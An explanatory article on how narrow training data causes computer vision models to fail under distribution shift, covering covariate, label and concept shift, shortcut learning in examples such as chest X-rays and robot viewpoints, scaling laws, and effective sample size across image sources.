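# How the amount and variety of training data limit computer vision in deployment

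## What it means to deploy a vision model outside its development data

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which animal a photograph shows, where the pedestrians are in a video frame, or whether two portraits show the same face. To train a current vision model, developers collect images, label each with the right answer, and adjust the model until its outputs agree with those answers. The images show particular people in particular places, taken with particular cameras, and a model often does worse when any of these change. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% lost accuracy on external datasets. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks diseased cases above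 healthy ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

### Training, validation and test sets

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A label is the answer that goes with it, such as a species name, a diagnosis or a box around a pedestrian. The model is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, the model computes outputs for a small batch of images, a formula called the loss measures how far those outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps repeat with each new batch.

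Write x for an image, y for its label, f for the model and ℓ for the loss. Training searches for the f that makes the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that the average loss on the training images is a substitute for the real target, the expected loss over the whole population of images. Nobody can compute that expected loss because nobody has all the images. The average is a good substitute only to the extent that the training images resemble a random draw from that population.

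Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use the name development data for all the labelled images with which a team trains and tests a model in the laboratory. Teams usually divide them in three. The training set determines the weights. The validation set lets developers watch for overfitting, where the model fits its training images ever more closely and new images no better, and choose between candidate models. The test set stays aside until training is over and then supplies the score that the developers report. In practice teams reuse the same data over many rounds of development, and Castro and colleagues warn that information then leaks from the test set into training, so that the reported score becomes unrealistic. (Medical researchers also speak of external validation, which is a different thing: testing a finished model on data from an institution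 that supplied none of its training data.)

All three sets normally come from one mix of images, with its own people, objects, places and cameras. That mix is the development distribution.

### Kinds of vision system

A classifier assigns a label, such as "zebra" or "diseased", to a whole image. A detector finds objects within the image and gives each one a position and a score. A face matcher converts each face into a list of numbers and decides whether two faces belong to the same person by scoring how close their lists are. Detectors and face matchers both depend on an operating threshold, the score above which the system reports a detection or a match. Developers usually choose the threshold on development data, and a value that produces one false alarm a week in their own car park can produce dozens a week at another site.

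A vision-language model trains on images paired with text, often at very large scale, and can classify images from written descriptions or answer questions about them. A camera-guided robot turns images into movements, so an error changes the next image, which mostly doesn't happen in the other systems. If a gripper stops two centimetres short, its camera may be in a position that never occurs in the training data.

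### The assumption behind a test score

The standard assumption is that training and test images are independent draws from the same distribution. Beery (2024), in the MIT lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization*, writes this as the equation training distribution = test distribution, and points out that in reality people use models on different data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it the closed-world assumption and observe that developers often extend it to the images a system receives in operation.

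If a team shuffles its images and sets a tenth of them aside for testing, the training and test sets come from the same distribution. The test score therefore estimates how well the model does on more images of the same kind. The procedure does not check whether the images in deployment will be of that kind.

Even a small departure from the development data can lower accuracy. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was for years the standard benchmark for classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on a second test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%. The order of the models hardly changed, so the old test set had ranked them correctly. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of reusing the old test set. If accuracy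 falls this much on a careful replication, a score on images from one set of cameras is weak evidence of how well a model will do on images from another.

As Castro and colleagues note, performance is also difficult or impossible to measure in deployment, because the images come without correct answers. A team may learn of a drop only from complaints.

### Three forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the development distribution and the images a model meets in use. The standard classification rests on two ways of splitting the joint probability of images and labels:

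p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x) = p(y) × p(x given y)

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for any given image does not. Hodge and colleagues give the simple example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. Other causes they list include blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, heavier rain or fog than the designers expected, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained on photographs of dogs is shown drawings of dogs, which it should still label as dogs.

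Under label shift the frequency of the labels changes, so p(y) is different, while the images within each class look the same as before. Beery points to wildlife cameras: each one stays in a fixed place, and the mix of species differs from one to the next. A camera at a waterhole might record zebras all day, and one on a forest path almost none. (It is tempting to say that the images do not change here, and some introductions do say so. That is true only class by class; the overall pile of images from the forest path is obviously different.)

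Label shift matters because the meaning of a positive result depends on how common positives are. Suppose a model finds every sick person but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. On a balanced test set of 5,000 sick and 5,000 healthy people, it raises 500 false alarms and 5,000 true ones. If it screens 10,000 people of whom 100 are sick, it raises 990 false alarms and 100 true ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension* gives the same ratio, about ten false alarms to each true one, for a rare disease of the lung arteries, where most validated algorithms come from artificially balanced data at a single centre. The share of positives can differ greatly between institutions. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

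Under concept shift the meaning of the labels changes, so the same image would get a different label, and p(y given x) is different. Suppose two clinics photograph the retina with identical cameras to screen for diabetic eye disease, but one refers patients from grade 2 upwards and the other from grade 3. A grade 2 photograph is then positive at the first clinic and negative at the second, so no classifier that uses only the photograph can label it correctly at both. Castro and colleagues think it plausible that centres within one international project would differ in this way, because they use different grading scales or their annotators have unequal experience. They see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or redoing some of them. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise treats concept shift as the hardest form of shift to correct.

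The three forms of shift are easy to confuse but call for different responses. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, note that lightly recalibrating a model's outputs often corrects label shift but can badly degrade the model if the cause is a new scanner. They also tested ways of detecting shift without labels, and found that a model's outputs can look normal when the images have changed. In mammography, with 250 examinations, a monitor that compared only the model's outputs detected 25% of the changes in scanner mix. Monitors that compared image features detected at least 80%, except for one with random weights.

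*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same classification, unchanged, to large general-purpose models. Narrow training data causes errors mainly through covariate shift, because a new person, room or camera angle changes the image but not the correct answer.

### Quantity and diversity

Whether collecting more images helps depends on where they come from. Suppose a team that wants to detect deer beside roads can have either 20,000 frames from two cameras or 2,000 frames from 200 cameras. The first set has ten times the quantity (the number of training images), but the second has a hundred times as many sources. A source is one origin that many images share, such as a person, site, camera or hospital.

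Each fixed camera contributes one background, one mounting height, one lens and one local population of animals. More frames from that camera may show different weather or a deer in a new posture, but they repeat nearly everything else, including the background. With only two backgrounds in the training set, the model may learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. For example, if most of the deer images come from the camera with a fence in view, the model may use the fence to predict deer.

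The 20,000 frames are still the better choice for a landowner who will only ever run the model on those two cameras. With only ten frames per camera, the 2,000 may well include no deer at many sites. Diversity means both how many separate sources the images come from and how much those sources differ. Two hundred identical cameras along one straight road, for example, differ very little from each other.

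Published datasets vary enormously in this respect. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled a set of benchmarks in which every item carries a record of its source, which they call a domain. Four of their image datasets look like this:

| Images | Source | Number of images | Number of sources | Images per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Hospital | 455,954 | 5 | about 91,000 |
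| Cells | Laboratory batch | 125,510 | 51 | about 2,500 |
| Wild animals | Camera | 203,029 | 323 | about 630 |
| Wheat | Place and time | 6,515 | 47 | about 140 |

The tissue collection has seventy times as many images as the wheat collection but about a ninth as many sources. Its images come from only five hospitals, so despite its size it provides little information about how hospitals vary.

Koh and colleagues treat the training data and the deployment data as mixtures of sources with different weights. A model's average error in use is therefore the average of its errors on each source, weighted by how often that source occurs. Suppose a detector misses 5% of deer at its two development cameras and 30% at new ones. If nine in ten deer pass new cameras, it misses 27.5% overall. The miss rate measured on the two original cameras will still be 5%, however many frames are tested.

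When a condition is present but rare in the training data, reweighting can partly compensate. Dive into Deep Learning describes weighting each training image by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. If night frames are 1% of the training set and 50% of deployment, each one counts fifty times. In a training set of 20,000 frames, the model then depends heavily on just 200, which is possible but not ideal. If the training set has no night frames, the formula divides by zero, and reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

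An important property of training data is its coverage, the share of deployment conditions that it contains in useful numbers. Hodge and colleagues illustrate gaps in coverage with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. The designers did not intend the detector to recognize Chinese signs, but it may also fail to learn a rare European sign that they did intend it to recognize, because the training data contains only a handful of images of that sign.

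None of this settles how much diversity helps in practice. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that the quantity of pre-training data mattered most and the diversity of its images mattered little. Pre-training is the general training a model gets before it sees images of its own task.

### People, settings and viewpoints

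Three kinds of variety matter for most vision systems: people, settings and viewpoints. People differ in age, skin tone, build, clothing and movement. Settings differ in background, lighting, furniture, weather and what tends to happen there. The abstract of a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained on people on the sidewalk and could fail on jaywalkers. Viewpoints differ in the camera's height, angle, distance and lens. *Foundations of Computer Vision*, by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, uses multiple views as a central metaphor: we look at one physical scene from different angles, with different sensors and at different times. A model trained only on images taken from one height has only one of those views. *Dive into Deep Learning* mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face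 filled the frame, because its training set had none.

In deployment, these kinds of variety tend to change together. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain-tumour model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, then used in clinics with conventional scanners and a different range of ages. If accuracy falls, no one can tell from the drop alone whether the change in patients or the change in scanners caused it.

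### Why developers end up with narrow data

Few teams choose narrow data on purpose, and the most obvious reason they end up with it is cost. Expert labels are expensive, particularly where a laboratory test has to confirm the diagnosis. Hodge and colleagues add that some situations are too dangerous to collect data on. For example, teams don't stage real collisions to photograph them.

Access to data is a separate obstacle because hospitals hold sensitive records that they cannot freely share. A developer with one partner hospital gets data from only that hospital's patients and machines. Researchers have tried training models across institutions without centralizing the data, but *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that differences between the institutions' data then cause problems. The need for consent further limits the data when images show faces or the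 inside of homes, since people can refuse and those who agree may not be representative.

Training data can also differ from deployment data because developers collect what is convenient. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, diet, hormone levels and much else besides the disease, and the company wasted a good deal of money. Convenience can shape image datasets too. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, common weaknesses in that field include developing models at a single centre, using images from a specific device and excluding poor-quality pictures, which a busy clinic will produce.

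Most of these cases arise because recording another thousand frames with an installed camera takes almost no extra effort, while adding a camera requires a new site, permission and a trip. A team that measures its progress by the number of images will therefore tend to keep collecting them at the same site.

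## Why a model trained on narrow data learns the wrong cues

The deer detector described earlier was trained on frames from two cameras, one of which has a fence in view. Suppose every training image with a deer also shows the fence, and no other image does. A model that detects fences would then label every training image correctly, as would a model that detects deer. Both would have the same loss, because the loss depends only on outputs and labels. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call reliance on a cue like the fence shortcut learning, and argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of it.

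### A worked example with two cues

Reduce each image to two numbers. The label y is +1 for a deer and −1 for no deer. The object cue, which measures the animal itself, equals y. The background cue equals 2y, because the fence fills more of the frame than a deer does and gives a stronger signal. A linear classifier multiplies the two cues by weights a and b and adds the results:

score = a × (object cue) + b ×

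A positive score means "deer". To leave some room for error, require a margin of 1, meaning a score of at least 1 for every deer and at most −1 for every other image. On the training images both requirements come to the same inequality:

a + 2b ≥ 1

Many pairs of weights (a, b) satisfy a + 2b = 1. The pair (1, 0) uses only the object, (0, 0.5) uses only the background, and (0.2, 0.4) uses both. Common training methods tend towards the solution with the smallest weights, measured by a² + b². This sum is 1 for the object alone, 0.25 for the background alone, and 0.2 for the mixture, which is the minimum. With weights (0.2, 0.4), the background supplies 80% of each score and the object 20%.

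Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, reaches the same proportions without an explicit rule favoring small weights. Each image changes the weights in proportion to its cues, so the background weight b changes by twice as much as the object weight a. If both weights start at zero, b therefore stays at twice a however long training lasts.

When a deer appears where there is no fence, the object cue is still y, but the background cue is −2y. The score is then 0.2y − 0.8y = −0.6y, which has the wrong sign. The model therefore misses every deer away from the fence and falsely detects one in every empty frame that shows the fence.

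Even a million more images from the same two cameras would leave the solution at (0.2, 0.4), because each one repeats the inequality a + 2b ≥ 1. A single image with the flipped background adds the inequality a − 2b ≥ 1. Summing the two gives 2a ≥ 2, so a must be at least 1. The smallest weights are now (1, 0), which make the score equal to y on any background.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a version of this problem that uses real photographs. In all 2,066 training images, the bird's class matches its background, so there are no exceptions for reweighting to emphasize.

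### Why real networks need more than one counterexample

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed almost the same toy problem in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In theory, a few exceptions should eliminate the background cue, so they were puzzled that networks keep using backgrounds even when their training sets contain exceptions and the object's shape is enough to determine the label.

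Part of the explanation is that training stops too early. Suppose the background feature has size 2, the object feature has size 1, and the background is flipped in one of 1,000 images. At the start of training, all the images affect the weights about equally. The average update to the background weight is then proportional to (999 × 2 − 2)/1,000 = 1.996, compared with 1 for the object weight. Without the flipped image, the first figure would be 2. Later updates correct the error, but they get smaller as the loss falls. For linear classifiers, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution, relative to the object's, shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving it therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

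They also isolated this effect in neural networks. They started with a training set in which a false cue matched the label in half the images, then copied those images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. The copies contained nothing new, yet the network trained on the larger set was more vulnerable when the false cue changed. This differs from the two-cue example, where extra frames from the old cameras didn't help but did no harm.

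Real object cues are also messy. Some deer are blurred, distant or half hidden behind a tree, and a model needs large weights to classify every one of them by shape alone. It can use smaller weights if it classifies most images by background and fits only the exceptions another way, which in a large network can be memorization. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models to separate waterbirds from landbirds on images where most waterbirds appeared over water. The largest models classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but on new images they misclassified at least 42.4% of the worst-affected combination of bird and background. For a model too small to memorize every training image, that figure was 26.6%.

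All of these models were trained with extra weight on the rare combinations, so the reweighting described in the previous section does little for a network that can memorize the few images it applies to. In simulations, large models were no longer at a disadvantage once exceptions were as common as ordinary cases. The number of counterexamples needed depends on the size of the network, how noisy each cue is and what share of the data the exceptions make up.

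Even so, a network that uses the background has often learned something about the object too. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that an easier false cue slows learning of the true one, but a network given standard training still learns the true cue as long as the false one doesn't perfectly predict the label, though it also retains the false cue.

### Models with equal test scores

The weights (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4) all classify every frame from the two original cameras correctly, so each would score 100% on a test set drawn from those cameras. When the background is flipped, the object-only classifier, (1, 0), is still always right, but the other two are always wrong.

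D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the development distribution. Such models may behave very differently on other data. To measure this, the team trained 50 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Average accuracy on the original test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's accuracy on the original images gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

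The same study also tested ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease, which again differed only by chance. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The unfamiliar camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the smaller sample was unlikely to account for the extra variation (p = 0.007).

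Underspecification differs from cases where a false cue really does improve the development score. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink that doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. The ink carries information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the photograph may lack, so the best model for that dataset has to use it, and retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. When a training procedure is merely underspecified, some of the models it produces with different seeds may be fine, but an ordinary test score can't identify them.

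### Images reveal which dataset they come from

A background or a scanner can only act as a shortcut if the model can detect it. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) showed how easily a model can detect such cues. They trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets to tell which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. Because some of the datasets had different purposes, they repeated the test with only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and accuracy was 61%, against 20% by chance. Even the car pictures differed between datasets, with mostly side views in one and many racing cars in another.

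These differences came with a loss of performance. Car classifiers scored 53.4% in average precision, a measure that reflects both missed cars and false alarms, when tested on the dataset they had trained on, and 27.5% on the others. (The datasets also differed in difficulty. A person classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other datasets, on average, than on its own.)

The earlier test predated modern neural networks, and most of its datasets were small. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated it with large collections of images from the internet, which should be much harder to tell apart. After training on a million images from each of three collections, a network identified the origin of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by chance. Accuracy was above 62% for all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six. A network with only 7,000 weights still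 reached 72.4% on the first three collections.

Memorization can't explain this, because the network was tested on new images. Liu and He also ran a control in which the "datasets" were random samples from a single collection. The network could only memorize its training images, because there was no real difference between the samples to learn, and memorizing became harder as the number of images grew. With the real collections, training on more images improved accuracy on new images.

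What the network detects is less clear. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) warns against treating high accuracy in this game as direct evidence that collections differ in what their images depict. Some of the signal could come from image size or compression, for example. The distinction matters little for shortcut learning, since a compression artefact that always accompanies the same label predicts that label as well as a fence does. But the game shows only that information about the source is available, not whether models use it when they are meant to be doing another task. The best evidence on that comes from chest X-rays.

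### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gave an area under the curve of 0.861.

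A pneumonia model trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on pooled test images from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. The pooled score was misleading because recognizing the hospital helped the model rank patients across the two hospitals but not within either one. The model scored 0.815 at a third hospital system, in Indiana, so it ranked patients there about as well as those at each hospital it had trained on.

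To test the explanation directly, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how strongly the hospital predicted the disease:

| Pneumonia rate in training | Score on the two training hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 0.1% at Mount Sinai, 9.9% at NIH | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia. Making pneumonia rates differ between the hospitals raised the internal score and appeared to lower the external one. The external drop is less certain than the internal gain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the uncertainty ranges for its three scores overlap.

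One obvious marker was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but removing it would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Images from a single hospital can also come from distinct sources. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished the two departments' images without error. The researchers noticed the difference only when they inspected the images by hand.

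During the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 detectors on data close to the fence example, with all the positive images from one source and all the negative images from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, gathered from published papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

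A drop like that could have other causes, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This is stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy, because the edit left the patient's lungs unchanged.

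Careful collection reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. That check covered only those cues. When DeGrave and colleagues trained models on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, the models still did well on internal test data and poorly on data from elsewhere.

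### Camera position as a shortcut for robots

A camera's position can predict the right answer in training data, just as a hospital can. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and a different instruction filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. This is the mistake we would expect if the model used the viewpoint to choose the task. A lack of examples of either the viewpoint or the instruction doesn't explain the failure, because the model had seen both in training, though never together.

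Their wider concern is Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings pooled from separate laboratories. Each laboratory contributes a narrow range of tasks from a narrow range of viewpoints. For two datasets with nothing in common, Xing and colleagues derive the strength of the link between viewpoint and task as

4 / (C + 4)

on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. C adds up the variety of viewpoints and of tasks within each dataset, measured in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks, C is 4 × 3 = 12 and the link falls to 0.25. Variety inside each dataset therefore weakens the shortcut but never quite removes it, because the viewpoint still gives away the dataset. Removing it takes overlap, with the same tasks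 filmed from both sets of viewpoints.

*The Moving Eye* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a physical robot. One arm picked up objects using a wrist camera, while another held a second camera that could stay still or move. The study compared narrow training data with a mix of recordings from still and moving cameras in which the objects' positions also varied.

| Test | Success, narrow data | Success, mixed data |
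|---|---|---|
| Camera fixed as in training | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Camera moving | 43.0% | 83.0% |
| Pen holder where it was in training | 95.0% | 91.9% |
| Pen holder shifted by its own diameter | 71.9% | 90.6% |

The task was to put a pen in a holder. For the camera tests, the narrow training data came from one fixed viewpoint. For the holder tests, it came from many viewpoints, but only the pens moved within each group of five recordings, while the camera and holder stayed in place. Despite the varied viewpoints, moving the holder by its own width lowered performance by 23 percentage points. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned where the holder usually was, perhaps relative to the camera or the robot's base, and had not fully learned to find it.

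The mixed data fixed this, but it differed from the narrow data in both camera motion and holder position, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered. Varying the holder's position seems the more likely reason, since camera motion alone worked poorly. On the moving-camera test, a model trained only on moving-camera recordings succeeded 54.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one trained on many fixed viewpoints and 89.0% for one trained on a mix of one part moving to three parts fixed. Tang and colleagues attribute the poor result to images that varied too much for the model to learn from easily.

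### Failures without a false cue

The fall from 85% to 43% with a moving camera is harder to interpret than the holder result. The model may have relied on a fixed relation between camera and robot, but it had also never seen the scene from any other viewpoint. Some failures, such as the face detector's on close-ups, can be explained by missing examples alone.

The two-cue example can be extended to show how this happens. Add a third cue for snow, which is 0 in every training image. Since each image shifts a weight in proportion to its cue, the snow weight never moves from its random starting value. Say that value is 0.3, and the other weights are the ideal (1, 0). If a snowy day registers as 4, it adds 1.2 to every score, and an empty frame scores −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, a false alarm. With a starting value of −0.3 the model would miss deer instead. Snow had no correlation with deer in the training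 data, because there was no snow. (Training methods that shrink unused weights would help in this simple case.)

Nagarajan and colleagues produced a comparable failure in a real network. They added a coloured line to every training image, whatever its label, and made the line brighter in the test images, as a camera fault might. Accuracy fell by at least 27%. In another experiment, most of the cat and dog photographs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test images were green. In this second experiment, they eventually found a hidden correlation between the label and a difference between two colour channels.

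False cues and missing conditions are not always easy to tell apart as causes of failure. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) found that when a class has few training images, the regions a model uses to recognize it can be dominated by shortcuts such as the background. Correcting a false cue requires images that break the pairing, such as deer without the fence and the fence without deer, whereas a missing condition requires enough images of that condition, whatever else they show.

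## How many images and how many separate sources a model needs

The size of a training set can be measured by the number of images, n, or by the number of separate sources they come from, k. Researchers have measured the effect of n many times and found that it follows a fairly regular curve. Work on k includes fewer measurements and more theory, much of it recent.

### How error falls with the number of images

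In many tasks, a model's error falls with the number of training images roughly as

error = a × n^(−c) + e

Researchers find the constants a, c and e by training on several amounts of data and fitting the curve. The first term is a power law that shrinks as n grows, and the second term, e, is a floor that n does not affect. If a = 5, c = 0.5 and e = 0.04, the error is 9% (0.05 + 0.04) with 10,000 images, 6.5% with 40,000 and 4.5% with a million, and it never falls below 4%. Halving the first term takes 2^(1/c) times as many images, which is 4 times as many if c is 0.5 and 32 times as many if c is 0.2.

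*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides the learning curve into three regions. With very few images, models learn little. With more images, error falls as a power law, and then the curve flattens as error nears a floor. Mislabelled images contribute to this floor, as do cases so ambiguous that no rule could classify them all correctly. The study reached the flat region only in toy problems.

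Prato, Guiroy and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for the Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-trained Image Classifiers*, trained networks on five amounts of ImageNet data, from 6.25% to 100%. They then gave each network one example of each of five unfamiliar classes, taken from other datasets, and asked it to sort new images among them. For ResNet18, a common network, the fitted error in per cent was

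39.95 + (n / 818,000)^(−0.82)

This comes to 45.6% at 100,000 images and 40.8% at a million. If the fit is right, adding more ImageNet images, however many, would gain less than one percentage point.

Even well above any minimum number of images, adding more can improve a model only slowly. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports a scaling exponent of only 0.03 from 5,000 to a million satellite and aerial images, excluding training runs that failed. If that exponent is the slope on a log-log plot of loss against number of images, ten times as many images lower the loss by about 7%.

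### What the floor includes

The error floor e depends on the test images. If they come from the development distribution, e includes only errors from problems such as blur, ambiguity and wrong labels. If they come from deployment, e also includes errors caused by conditions missing from the training data, and adding more training images of the same kind cannot remove those errors.

The deer detector from the first section missed 5% of deer at its two original cameras but 27.5% overall, because nine in ten deer passed new cameras. If more frames from the original cameras eliminated every miss there and changed nothing elsewhere, the miss rate would fall from 5% to zero on the development test set but only from 27.5% to 27% overall.

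Computer-generated images are a good way to study this floor because a team can make as many as it likes. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, trained networks on generated scenes, trained them further on a small set of real photographs, and tested them on other real photographs. As the number of generated images grew, the error approached a floor that they call the transfer gap. If this floor is higher than the error a user can accept, generating more scenes with the same settings is useless, and the team has to change something about the scenes, such as the objects or the lighting. Their full formula, with n generated images and s real ones, is

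error = δ × (γ + n^(−α)) × s^(−β)

where the Greek letters are fitted constants. With unlimited generated images the error is still δ × γ × s^(−β), which only more real photographs can reduce. (For simplicity, they assume that unlimited real photographs would bring the error to zero.)

Until the curve has begun to flatten, the fitted floor e is too unreliable to show whether to stop collecting data. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) fitted a formula with a floor to curves whose true floor was zero, and the fitted floor's share ranged from 0.01 to 0.98 depending on the shape of the curve. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), separate estimates of the same law, each based on 128 training runs, were similar near the data but gave widely different floors.

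The floor can depend on the classification method as well as the data, although *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as "intrinsic to the dataset". One network that Prato and colleagues trained had a fitted floor of 38.4%, 27.7% or 30.1%, depending on how it sorted the unfamiliar classes. For models trained on images and text, *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) still found that formulas with a floor predicted held-out results better than formulas without one, but those curves tracked computing power rather than the number of images.

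### Why images from one source count for less

The power law counts every image equally, but two frames from one camera usually have more in common than two frames from different cameras. Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in medicine, where patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines as the share of total variation that lies between groups:

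ρ = (variance between sources) / (variance between sources + variance within sources)

If ρ is 0, images from one source are no more alike than images from different sources. If ρ is 1, all images from a source are identical in whatever the team is measuring, so a second image from that source adds no information.

Suppose a team wants to estimate an average, such as the share of frames that a finished model gets wrong across all possible sites. It has k sources with m images each, so n = k × m. Set the total variance to 1. The variation between sources averages out only over the k sources, so it adds ρ/k to the variance of the estimate. The variation within sources averages out over all n images and adds (1 − ρ)/n. Together they come to

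ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/n = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n

With n independent images, the variance would be 1/n. The images are therefore worth a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.05, the number of cameras makes an enormous difference:

| Cameras | Frames per camera | Total frames | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40 |
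| 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 198 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,826 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,379 |

The top and bottom rows are the two deer datasets from the first section. The bottom dataset has a tenth as many frames but is about 35 times as useful for estimating an average over all sites.

However many frames each camera records, the effective sample size stays below k/ρ. At ρ = 0.05, the limit is 20 for one camera and 200 for ten, and 20,000 frames from ten cameras almost reach it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many observations from a single group equal a given number of independent ones. At the same ρ, it takes 19 frames from one camera to match 10 independent frames and 361 to match 19, while no number of frames from one camera can match 20.

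The value 0.05 is only an example. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations in practice are between 0 and 0.20. That range comes from studies of people in groups, and images from a fixed camera could easily be more alike. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) use 0.6 for short brain recordings, which makes 600 recordings from 30 people equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Since ρ is rarely known precisely, they recommend treating the number of independent people or sites as the main sample size.

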